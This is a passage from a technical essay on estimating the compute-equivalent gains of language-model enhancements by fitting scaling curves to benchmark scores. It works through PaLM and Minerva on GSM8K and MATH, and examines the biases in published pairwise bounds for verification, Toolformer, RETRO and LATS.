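A line fitted to real models usually averages over the steep and shallow parts of the curve rather than matching its midpoint slope, so it can overestimate or underestimate the CEG. For example, five models on the same true curve, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 25.7%, 27.3%, 31.8%, 43.0% and 62.5%. The best-fitting line through these scores rises by 8.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement that lifts the third model to the fourth model's score has a true CEG of 10, but the line gives 3.6. An enhancement that lifts the fourth model to the fifth model's score also has a true CEG of 10, but the line gives 55.

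Most of the error comes from the two smallest models, which score within five points of chance. Fitting the line without them gives 6.6 and 12. Krajewski and colleagues drop such runs for a related reason. They noticed that scores this close to chance vary more and distort the fit.

A straight line does nearly as well as the sigmoid in the middle of the score range, from one-fifth to four-fifths of the way between floor and ceiling (40% to 85% on this test). A line joining the two ends of this section of the curve stays within 1.3 points of it, and the resulting error in the CEG is at most a factor of 1.17. Benchmark noise can easily hide a difference of 1.3 points, so scores from this section alone rarely show which shape is correct.

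### Why the sigmoidal inverse becomes unstable

Even with the right curve, a small error in the enhanced score can cause a large error in the CEG near the ends, where the slope is close to zero. The error in $\log_{10}C'$ equals the score error divided by the slope. In the same example, measuring the enhanced score one point too high inflates the CEG by a factor of 1.11 at 62.5%, 1.6 at 95% and 4.1 at 98%. At 100% the formula divides by zero, and if the ceiling is set below 100%, the formula has no solution for scores above it. Near chance, measuring 26% instead of 27% shrinks the CEG by a factor of 4.1.

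The floor can also be wrong. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores. The average was 29.1%, not 25%, on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, and 53% on the two-option test PIQA. If an enhancement raises a model's score from 33% to 38% and $B$ is 0.5, the CEG is 3.1 with a floor of 25% and 5.9 with a floor of 29%.

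### How a wrong ceiling moves the answer

Suppose a plain model scores 50% on a test with a floor of 25%, and a plain model with ten times the compute scores 70%. For any fixed ceiling above 70%, exactly one sigmoid passes through both points. The table shows two enhancements, one that raises the smaller model's score to 60% and one that raises the larger model's score to 80%.

| Assumed ceiling | CEG, smaller model lifted to 60% | CEG, larger model lifted to 80% |
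|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 82% | 2.8 | 19 |

The first enhanced score lies between the two plain scores, which constrain the curve on both sides. The second lies beyond them, so the estimated compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the assumed ceiling and becomes infinite if that ceiling is 80%.

Mislabelled and ambiguous questions often put a benchmark's true ceiling below 100%, so one option is to fit the ceiling along with the curve's other parameters. Krajewski and colleagues did this by adding a constant to their power law. The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% on seven of twelve benchmarks. On three it was between 90% and 95%, which they considered meaningful. On the other two, WinoGrande and WebQS, it was 77.6% and 51%, which they judged unlikely to be correct.

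A curve with the wrong ceiling can still predict well. On WebQS, the curve with the implausible 51% ceiling had an average error of 0.3 points on larger models, compared with 1.7 points for the curve without a fitted ceiling. Accurate predictions slightly beyond the data are therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is right. Checking the benchmark's answer key would give better evidence.

The fitted ceiling also depends on the type of curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared a sigmoid with a power law, $p = u - D/C^B$, on a single 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run of an 8-billion-parameter model. The power law gave a ceiling of a 100% pass rate when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74% when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

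The run is a reason for caution about fitted ceilings, though it doesn't directly test pretraining compute or model size. Well above the midpoint, the sigmoid reduces to the same power law, so the two curves differ mainly at low compute, yet that difference moved the ceiling by 35 points. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 evaluation points and still found it hard to fit the ceiling, midpoint and steepness together, so they tried a grid of ceilings and midpoints and fitted only the steepness for each pair. A baseline curve with four or five model sizes provides far less data.

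### Which curves predict best

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to predict benchmark scores directly from compute, using sigmoid functions of log compute. Later studies have used that approach as a baseline.

The largest direct comparison is by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, who trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. In their main test, which used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted each curve to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points for the two-parameter power law and 2.5 for the six-parameter broken power law, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks. Both did worst on GSM8K, with errors of 5.6 and 8.1 points respectively. The power law for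 GSM8K rises by roughly 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 5.6 points changes the CEG by a factor of about 1.5.

They also tested the two-step route, with either a straight line or a sigmoid from loss to score.

| Curve | Average error on the runs used for fitting (points, root mean square) | Average error on larger models (points, absolute) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in −log accuracy | 1.1 | 1.5 |
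| Broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two-step, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The broken power law fitted the training runs best but did not predict best, as one would expect from a curve with more parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor results of the two-step route to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. That is plausible, but both two-step versions also fitted the original runs worse on average than the direct curves, so a poor fit may be part of the explanation. Truong and colleagues report that the sigmoid in the second step is also sensitive to the starting values of the fit.

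The direct power law assumes a constant number of tokens per parameter, which many open families don't have. For those, Krajewski and colleagues give a version with separate terms for parameters $N$ and tokens $D$:

$$-\ln q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

On held-out runs with more compute or more tokens per parameter, its average error was 1.8 points. The least compute for a given score can be derived in the same way as the least compute for a given loss, and is proportional to $(-\ln q)^{-(1/\alpha+1/\beta)}$. This corrects for overtraining without assuming that the score depends only on loss. But it has four parameters, and fitting them requires models that vary in both size and tokens per parameter.

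Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extrapolated further, but within a single model's training run. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and predicted its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. A sigmoid in log compute was off by 5.5 points on average, and a curve based on loss on general web text was off by 5.9.

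Patel and colleagues' own method missed by 2.4 points. It replaces the loss with a proxy metric, a statistic of the model's next-token predictions on an expert-written solution, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. A proxy metric could also replace loss in the two-step route to a CEG. However, their method was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they have not shown that the fits hold across model sizes.

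Curves that fit the early checkpoints well did not always predict the final one well. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, all three curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores within the fitted range ($R^2 > 0.9$). But at the final checkpoint, the proxy curve was off by 0.3 points, the loss curve by 9.4 and the sigmoid by 10.5.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

These studies test extrapolation, whereas a CEG needs only interpolation if the enhanced score lies between the scores of plain models, so the curves that extrapolate best may not be the best for estimating a CEG. For example, when Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken power law to all their GSM8K runs, the resulting curve levelled off at an accuracy of 152%. On all twelve benchmarks, the fitted bend was above the compute of the largest model. Such a curve is useless for predicting much larger models, but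 it can closely follow the observed scores, which are all that an interpolated CEG uses.

Interpolation also limits how wrong the estimate can be. If scores rise with compute and the measurements are accurate, the compute needed to match a score must lie between that of the two neighbouring models, whatever the shape of the curve. If those models are three times apart in compute, a bad choice of curve could then put the estimate off by at most a factor of 3. The choice matters more for PaLM because its sizes are eight or nine times apart.

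### Leaving out a middle-sized model

A more relevant test is to remove one of the middle-sized models, fit the curve to the others and predict the missing one. (Removing the smallest or largest model would test extrapolation again.) The curve can predict the missing model's score from its compute, or the compute needed to reach its actual score. Dividing this predicted compute by the compute the model actually used gives a ratio in the same units as a CEG, which should be 1.

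Suppose four hypothetical models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP score 33%, 42%, 64% and 81% on a four-option test. The table gives the results of leaving out each of the two middle models in turn. The last column gives the CEG, estimated from all four models, of an enhancement that lifts the 10²¹ model from 42% to 52%.

| Curve | Predicted score at 10²¹ (actual 42%) | Compute ratio | Predicted score at 10²² (actual 64%) | Compute ratio | CEG |
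|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 48.7% | 0.38 | 63.0% | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| Sigmoidal, floor 25%, ceiling 100% | 44.6% | 0.67 | 61.8% | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| Power law in −log accuracy | 48.1% | 0.45 | 65.3% | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Lines between neighbours | 48.5% | 0.38 | 61.5% | 1.34 | 2.9 |

The sigmoid has the lowest typical error overall, a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the power law, 1.7 for the log-linear fit and 1.9 for the lines between neighbouring models. Its advantage comes entirely from the held-out model at 10²¹, and it does worse than the log-linear fit on the other one. Two held-out models are too few to establish which curve is best, but the error at 10²¹ matters more because the base model is at that scale.

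The log-linear fit gives a low CEG because it overestimates the base model's score. With all four models included, the line passes through 46.7% at 10²¹ FLOP, but the base model scored only 42%. Almost half of the ten-point improvement therefore only brings the score up to the line and doesn't count toward the CEG. A leave-one-out test is a good way to detect this kind of misfit.

The test is harder than the real task because removing a model widens the gap that the curve has to cover, here from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. For straight lines between neighbouring points, the error due to curvature grows roughly with the square of the gap on a log scale, so it is about four times as large in the test as in normal use. These lines can therefore come last in the test and still give a CEG close to the sigmoid's. The test is fairer for comparing curves fitted to all the remaining points.

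There must also be enough models left to fit the curve after one is removed. With three sizes, removing the middle one leaves two, just enough for a two-parameter curve. Counting the removed model, a sigmoid with a free floor and ceiling needs at least five sizes, and a one-bend broken power law needs at least seven.

### A rule of choice

The choice of curve depends mainly on how many unenhanced models score at least five points above chance, and on whether the enhanced score is between one-fifth and four-fifths of the way from floor to ceiling.

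| Usable model sizes | Enhanced score in the middle band | Enhanced score outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Line between the two models | Sigmoid with fixed floor and ceiling, reported with the range between the two models |
| 3 or 4 | Log-linear if all the plain scores are in the band too, otherwise a sigmoid with fixed floor and ceiling | Sigmoid or power law in −log accuracy, with several plausible ceilings |
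| 5 to 9 | The two-parameter curve with the smallest leave-one-out error | The same, with several plausible ceilings |
| 10 or more | Any curve that passes the leave-one-out test, including a broken power law | Sigmoid with a fitted ceiling, provided some plain scores come close to it |

If the enhanced score is within about five points of chance or of the ceiling, no curve gives a reliable number, and a bound from the nearest plain model is safer. If the enhanced score is higher than every plain score, the compute of the largest plain model gives a lower bound. Any estimate above that bound is an extrapolation and should be repeated with different assumed ceilings. The two-step route is worth trying when most plain models are still at chance but their losses on the benchmark's questions are available. If two curves do about equally well in the leave-one-out test, the result should include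 both answers, because the difference between them is part of the uncertainty.

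## Reading off the matching compute, worked through with numbers

Google's PaLM and Minerva models make a good worked example because there are only three baseline scores, which keeps the calculation short. The baseline curve comes from the GSM8K scores of the three plain PaLM models. PaLM 8B is the base model, and Minerva 8B with majority voting is the enhanced model.

This combines two enhancements, further training and majority voting. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva 8B, which is PaLM 8B trained on another 164 billion tokens. About 95% of those tokens came from scientific papers and mathematical web pages with the formulas left intact. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions to each question (100 in this case) and submits the most common final answer.

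The GSM8K prompt includes worked reasoning, so the gain calculated here is in addition to any gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the PaLM scores from an earlier Google paper instead of rerunning the models, so the set-ups may differ slightly.

### The scores and the compute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists the training compute of the smallest and largest PaLM models, and the 6ND formula gives the compute of the middle one.

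| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Multiple of PaLM 8B | $x$ (log₁₀ of the multiple) | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 3.74 × 10²² | 1 | 0 | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 2.90 × 10²³ | 7.75 | 0.889 | 33.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 67.5 | 1.829 | 56.5% |

Minerva 8B with voting scores 28.4%. Because $x$ measures compute relative to the base model, the CEG is $10^{x^*}$, where $x^*$ is the value of $x$ at which the baseline curve reaches 28.4%.

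These figures use rounded model sizes. The exact parameter counts are 8.63, 62.50 and 540.35 billion, and using them would lower each of the three estimates below by 4 to 6%.

Comparing the enhanced score with the plain ones gives bounds on the CEG before any fitting. Here 28.4% is between PaLM 8B's 4.1% and PaLM 62B's 33.0%, so the CEG must be between 1 and 7.75 if scores rise with compute.

### The log-linear fit

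The least-squares line $p = a + bx$ has the slope

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(p-\bar p)}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x = 0.9062$ and $\bar p = 31.2$ are the averages over the three models.

| Model | $x-\bar x$ | $p-\bar p$ | Product | $(x-\bar x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | −0.9062 | −27.1 | 24.56 | 0.8212 |
| PaLM 62B | −0.0169 | 1.8 | −0.03 | 0.0003 |
| PaLM 540B | 0.9231 | 25.3 | 23.35 | 0.8521 |
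| Sum | | | 47.88 | 1.6736 |

The slope is 47.88/1.6736 = 28.61 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the intercept is 31.2 − 28.61 × 0.9062 = 5.27. Setting the line equal to the enhanced score gives

$$x^* = \frac{28.4-5.27}{28.61} = 0.808, \qquad \text{CEG} = 10^{0.808} = 6.4.$$

The matching compute is 6.4 × 3.74 × 10²², or about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The straight line in log-odds

A sigmoidal fit with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line when each score $p$ is replaced with the logarithm of its odds, $\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a score of 33.0% has odds of 0.330/0.670 = 0.4925, and their logarithm is −0.3076. The other two PaLM scores become −1.3690 and 0.1136.

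The average of the three is −0.5210. The $x$ values haven't changed, so the denominator of the slope is still 1.6736. The products now sum to 1.3506, which gives a slope of 0.8070 and an intercept of −0.5210 − 0.8070 × 0.9062 = −1.2523. The enhanced score has odds of 0.284/0.716 = 0.3966, with a logarithm of −0.4016, so

$$x^* = \frac{-0.4016+1.2523}{0.8070} = 1.054, \qquad \text{CEG} = 10^{1.054} = 11.3.$$

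### Joining the points

The enhanced score is (28.4 − 4.1)/(33.0 − 4.1) = 84.1% of the way from PaLM 8B's score to PaLM 62B's. The same fraction of the distance in log compute is 0.841 × 0.889 = 0.748, so the CEG is 10^0.748 = 5.6.

### Choosing among the three answers

| Curve | Score at PaLM 8B (actual 4.1%) | Score at PaLM 62B (actual 33.0%) | Score at PaLM 540B (actual 56.5%) | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
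| Log-linear | 5.3% | 30.7% | 57.6% | 6.4 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 5.3% | 22.6% | 62.6% | 11.3 |
| Lines between neighbours | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 5.6 |

The estimate of 11.3 must be too high if scores rise with compute, because PaLM 62B scores more than 28.4% with 7.75 times the compute of PaLM 8B. The error arises because the log-odds line puts PaLM 62B more than ten points too low. Fitting in log-odds also gives the lowest score a lot of influence, since a one-point change at 4.1% moves the log-odds between five and six times as far as a one-point change at 33%. Fitting the same S-curve directly to the scores lowers the CEG to about 8, which is still slightly too high.

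The main problem is that one sigmoid with this floor and ceiling can't fit all three PaLM scores. From 8B to 62B the odds of a correct answer rise 11.5-fold, but from 62B to 540B they rise only 2.6-fold, for a slightly larger step in compute. The S-shape itself matters less. A sigmoid through just PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B, the two neighbours of the enhanced score, gives 6.5, close to the 5.6 from a straight line through the same points.

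The five-point rule from the previous section would exclude PaLM 8B from the fit anyway, since chance on GSM8K is about 0%. The line through the two larger models reaches 28.4% at 5.1 times PaLM 8B's compute. This extrapolates slightly below PaLM 62B but stays within the limit of 7.75. The curves that stay within the limit give a CEG between about 5 and 6.5.

The log-linear fit can also be used to separate the gains from the two enhancements. Without voting, Minerva 8B scores 16.2%, which corresponds to a CEG of 2.4. Voting multiplies that by another 2.7.

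### Which compute to divide by

The calculations above divide by the compute that PaLM 8B's pretraining actually took, as Davidson and colleagues do. The alternative is to divide by the compute at which the baseline curve gives the base model's own score $p$:

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{curve}} = \frac{f^{-1}(p^*)}{f^{-1}(p)}.$$

If the curve passes exactly through the base model, the two versions agree. Otherwise, the version that uses actual compute equals the other version multiplied by $f^{-1}(p)/C$. For an enhancement that does nothing, $p^*$ equals $p$, so the gain from that version is $f^{-1}(p)/C$ instead of 1.

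Suppose someone adds a useless sentence to PaLM 62B's prompt and the score stays at 33.0%. The log-linear fit reaches 33.0% at 9.3 times PaLM 8B's compute, but PaLM 62B used 7.75 times as much. The useless sentence therefore gets a CEG of 9.3/7.75 = 1.2 with the log-linear fit, and 1.9 with the log-odds fit.

| Base model | Gain from doing nothing, log-linear | Gain from doing nothing, line in log-odds |
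|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| PaLM 62B | 1.20 | 1.91 |
| PaLM 540B | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The curve-based denominator would make every entry exactly 1. Whether it is the better choice depends on why the base model is off the curve.

The base model may fall below the curve because it was trained inefficiently. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025), which fits GSM8K pass rates against pretraining compute, derives a penalty that explains when a training recipe falls short of compute-optimal scaling. If so, and if the curve describes efficiently trained models, the curve-based denominator is better because it corrects for the wasted compute.

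If the base score $p$ is off because of luck on the test, dividing by the base model's actual compute is safer than dividing by the compute read off the curve at $p$. The curve-based value would bring the error in $p$ into the denominator, and the same luck may not affect the enhanced score, so the errors may not cancel.

A badly shaped curve is harder to deal with. In the Minerva example, using the curve-based denominator raises the log-linear estimate from 6.4 to 7.1 and the log-odds estimate from 11.3 to 15.8. Both curves are too high at PaLM 8B, which makes $f^{-1}(p)$ too small, and too low at PaLM 62B, which makes the matching compute too large. These two errors multiply, but they would be more likely to cancel if the enhancement were small, because the curve would then be off by a similar amount at both scores.

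Sometimes the curve-based denominator doesn't exist. On MMLU-STEM, a set of four-option science and mathematics questions, PaLM 8B scores 22.0%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A curve with its floor at 25% never reaches that score.

I would divide by the base model's actual compute and also report the gain calculated for the unmodified base model, which should be 1. If it is far from 1, it's better to change the curve than the denominator. Straight lines between neighbouring points avoid this problem because they always pass through the base model's point.

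Neither denominator includes fine-tuning compute. Davidson and colleagues use chip-hours to estimate that fine-tuning Minerva took about 10% as much compute as pretraining, but they compare it with the pretraining of the largest PaLM model. Minerva 8B was fine-tuned on 164 billion tokens after pretraining on 780 billion, which adds 21% to its pretraining compute. Including this in the denominator would lower the log-linear estimate from 6.4 to 5.3.

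### Checking the published Minerva gains

Davidson and colleagues fitted log-linear curves to the plain PaLM scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains middle- and high-school mathematics problems, and OCWCourses contains 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT courses. The scores below all come from Lewkowycz and colleagues.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
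| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | 5.9% | 33.0% | 39.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | 7.1% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 25.4% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 43.4% |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 12.9% | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| Minerva 62B with voting | 43.4% | 23.5% | 68.5% | 63.5% |

According to a footnote, Davidson and colleagues used the 8B model as the baseline for MATH and OCWCourses and the 62B model for GSM8K and MMLU-STEM. Repeating the log-linear calculation for both sizes, with actual compute in the denominator, shows which size each published figure matches.

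| Benchmark | Enhancement | Published CEG | Recalculated, 8B | Recalculated, 62B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Fine-tuning | 1,700 | 1,600 | 500,000 |
| MATH | Fine-tuning and voting | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 | 4.5 billion |
| OCWCourses | Fine-tuning | 67 | 70 | 460 |
| OCWCourses | Fine-tuning and voting | 2,400 | 2,700 | 1.4 million |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuning | 5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuning and voting | 6 | 6.4 | 21 |
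| MMLU-STEM | Fine-tuning | 5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| MMLU-STEM | Fine-tuning and voting | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The four figures for MATH and OCWCourses match the 8B model, as the footnote says, to within about 11%. Slightly different compute figures could explain the remaining gaps. For fine-tuning alone on MMLU-STEM, both sizes give about 5, so we can't tell from the published figure which size was used.

The published 5 for fine-tuning on GSM8K is closer to the 5.7 that the 62B model gives, though 5.7 would normally round to 6. The curve-based denominator would give 4.8, but it would also change the 70 for OCWCourses to 109, so it can't have produced the whole table. Perhaps 5.7 was rounded down.

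The published gains with voting on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, 6 and 12, don't fit the footnote. They match the 8B model, whereas the 62B model gives 21 and 16. Even without fitting a curve, the GSM8K scores show that 6 is too low for the 62B model. Minerva 62B with voting scores 68.5% and plain PaLM 540B scores 56.5%, so the gain must be more than the 8.7-fold difference in compute between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B.

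The table's GSM8K gains of 5 for fine-tuning and 6 for fine-tuning with voting appear to come from different model sizes, so the small increase may not mean that voting adds little. Within the 8B model, voting multiplies the gain by 2.7. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and colleagues give a combined gain of 30 on STEM benchmarks, which neither model size reproduces.

### Enhanced scores above the largest plain model

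On MATH, the best plain PaLM model scores 8.8%, and Minerva 8B scores 14.1% even without voting. Minerva's score is above the range of the baseline data, so the published gains of 1,700 and 1,200,000 are extrapolations.

A gain of 1,600 gives a matching compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 24 times the compute of PaLM 540B. With voting, the matching compute is 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 16,000 times the compute of PaLM 540B and about 2,000 times the common estimate for GPT-4. Both figures are based on three scores between 1.5% and 8.8%.

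At that distance, almost everything depends on the shape of the curve:

| Minerva 8B on MATH | Score | CEG, log-linear | CEG, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.1% | 1,600 | 190 |
| Fine-tuning and voting | 25.4% | 1,100,000 | 1,000 |

Both curves pass within 0.6 points of every plain PaLM score, but their estimates of the matching compute with voting differ by a factor of about 1,000. The log-linear figures are probably much too high. PaLM's MATH score rises by 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models and by 4.7 points between the two larger ones. If the curve keeps getting steeper, as one would expect for scores this close to zero, a larger PaLM would reach 25.4% with far less compute than the straight line predicts. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear model doesn't capture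 the true scaling.

Minerva 8B beats PaLM 540B on MATH, so the lower bound on its gain is 67.5, the ratio of PaLM 540B's compute to PaLM 8B's. This holds with or without voting, and we can't tell from the baseline scores how much voting adds. The bound is somewhat too high because PaLM 540B was undertrained, and the conversion to compute-optimal training described earlier would lower it to about 49.

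Davidson and colleagues' summary table gives this bound as "> 67" for fine-tuning alone. For fine-tuning with voting, it gives "> 2000" on the two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and OCWCourses. Unlike the first figure, this one can only come from the extrapolated line, because no plain PaLM model has 2,000 times the compute of PaLM 8B. A straight line in log-odds gives about 1,000 on MATH and 200 on OCWCourses. The defensible figure for both benchmarks is still "more than 67".

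Even that is fragile for fine-tuning alone on OCWCourses, where Minerva 8B scores 7.7% and PaLM 540B scores 7.1%, a difference of less than two questions out of 272.

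## What to do with only two or three model sizes

The PaLM example had three plain scores to fit, but many papers that introduce an enhancement report only one or two. Davidson and colleagues therefore usually compared a single pair of models instead of fitting a curve. For each benchmark, their procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Find every case in which a smaller model with the enhancement outscores a larger model without it. The two should share an architecture and training method if possible.
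2. Divide the larger model's pretraining compute by the smaller model's, and report the ratio as a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain.
3. If the enhanced model falls just short of the larger one, use the ratio as a rough estimate. "Just short" means that the shortfall is small compared with how much scores vary across model sizes.
4. If neither applies, fit a curve, provided there are plain scores at three or more sizes and a simple curve fits them well.
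5. Keep the highest figure for the benchmark, unless there is a specific reason to reject that pair.

The bound holds because the larger plain model scores lower than the enhanced one. If plain models' scores rise with compute, a plain model would need more compute than the larger one used to match the enhanced model's score.

### Verification and Toolformer

In verification, a language model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picks the one it rates highest. On GSM8K, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored the 175-billion-parameter model without one. Both models were fine-tuned on the same 7,500 problems, so the comparison isolates the effect of the verifier. Davidson and colleagues give the compute-equivalent gain as more than 26. They presumably divided 175 billion by 6.7 billion,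 the parameter count of the GPT-3 model of about that size, because dividing by 6 billion gives 29.

No larger plain model was tested, so the true gain could be 30 or 3,000. Bounds like this depend heavily on which model sizes were available. If the larger model had been GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, the bound for the same verifier would have been only "more than 2".

Toolformer's bound is less secure because it comes from comparing different model families. Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. *Toolformer* (2023) tested it on three sets of statements with a missing fact, where it beat the best GPT-J model without tools by 5 to 19 points and also outscored GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is estimated at more than 20.

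That figure assumes that a larger GPT-J would have scored about as well as GPT-3 for the same compute. But GPT-3 was badly undertrained, with fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter compared with roughly 70 for GPT-J. The conversion to compute-optimal training described earlier would lower the bound from 20 to about 15, and it can't correct for differences in the training data.

### When the enhanced model falls just short

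If the enhanced model scores below the larger plain model, the ratio of their sizes is an upper bound on the gain. Minerva 62B without voting scores slightly below plain PaLM 540B on GSM8K. The size ratio is 8.7, but a straight line between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B gives a gain of 6.0. The shortfall is 4.1 points, 17% of the difference between the two plain models, but ignoring it inflates the estimate by a factor of almost 1.5.

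The same shortfall would inflate the estimate more if the models were further apart in compute, by a factor of about 2.5 at a compute ratio of 200.

Davidson and colleagues also used the ratio to estimate the gain for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matches ChatGPT on a range of tests. The compute behind ChatGPT is unknown, so they assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, which gives a gain of about 10.

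### Why keeping the highest ratio biases the result

For a single base model and benchmark, keeping the highest ratio makes sense. If an enhanced 8-billion-parameter model beats plain models with 62 and 540 billion parameters, both ratios are valid lower bounds, but the higher one is more informative.

Keeping only the largest ratio is harder to justify when the pairs have different base models, as with RETRO, a technique that lets a model look up similar passages in a large text database. On C4, a collection of web text, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters beat a plain model with 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 8. A RETRO model with 425 million parameters beat a plain one with 7.5 billion, a ratio of about 17. Keeping only the 17 would describe just the base model with the most favourable evidence.

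The choice of benchmark matters even more. RETRO's gain is at least 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles, but it barely improves performance on two other datasets. The summary table in Davidson and colleagues accurately lists the gain as "> 43 on one next-word-prediction dataset; lower for others", but readers can easily forget the qualification.

Noise adds to the bias. Suppose an enhancement does nothing, and a model family has five sizes with true scores one point apart. If every measured score has a standard error of 2 points, each enhanced model has a 36% chance of beating the plain model one size up. With four such pairs, the chance that at least one produces a false lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain is 83%.

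When a paper reports several baselines, Davidson and colleagues reject pairs that use the weaker ones, which has the opposite effect and lowers the estimated gain. But they can't correct for what the original papers left out. Researchers may choose benchmarks on which their technique does well, and are more likely to include a larger plain model when their method compares well with it.

For this reason Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, call the pairwise ratio a "soft lower bound". They lowered the published figures, for example from 26 to 20 for verification, to estimate the gain on an average task, but describe these adjustments as ad hoc. It is better to choose the base model and benchmarks before seeing any scores, then report every pair.

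Even the choice of plain score can decide whether there is a bound at all. The gain above 10 for LATS, the agent scaffold mentioned earlier, comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9% and plain GPT-4 scored 80.1%. But Lifland and colleagues list four papers that measured plain GPT-4, with results of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored slightly below the highest of these, so a comparison with that result would not show a gain above 10.

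### A straight line through two plain models

With plain scores at two sizes, one can draw a line through them and calculate a gain directly. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two models' compute and let the gap be the difference between their scores. The slope of the line is $\text{gap}/\log_{10} r$ points per tenfold increase in compute. Dividing the gain in score by this slope gives the logarithm of the CEG, so

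$$\text{CEG} = r^{\,\text{gain}/\text{gap}}.$$

If the enhancement adds as many points as the larger model does, the CEG is $r$. If it adds half as many, the CEG is $\sqrt r$.

Davidson and colleagues used this formula for process supervision, an improved way of training a verifier. In ordinary "outcome" supervision, the verifier learns from whether a solution's final answer is correct. In process supervision, people check every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns from their judgments. With outcome supervision, the smaller model scored 52% on a mathematics benchmark, and a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72%. Process supervision added about 8 points, which gives

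$$200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

The estimate is fairly stable because the benchmark gain is less than half the gap between the models' scores. Changing the gap to 17 points gives an estimate of 12, and changing it to 23 points gives 6. Doubling the compute ratio raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues used the same formula for majority voting on five benchmarks, with Google's LaMDA and PaLM as the two plain models and a compute ratio of 7. On GSM8K, majority voting added 10.6 points and the gap between the plain models was 39.4, so the CEG was 7^(10.6/39.4), or 1.7. Their other four estimates were between 1.4 and 2. The shape of the curve between the two models can't cause a large error in any of these estimates, because the gains are all well below the gap and the models differ in compute by only a factor of seven. But LaMDA and PaLM belong to different families,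 so part of the gap may have nothing to do with compute.

### LATS and the 39 points

The formula becomes much less reliable when the gain is larger than the gap. LATS searches through many possible sequences of reasoning and actions, and it can look things up while it works. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. They took the gap from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompts on 500 HotpotQA questions. GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and GPT-4 scored 37.2%, a gap of about 15 points. With GPT-4's compute at an estimated 10 times that of GPT-3.5 and a gain of 39 points for LATS, the answer is

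$$10^{39/15} \approx 400.$$

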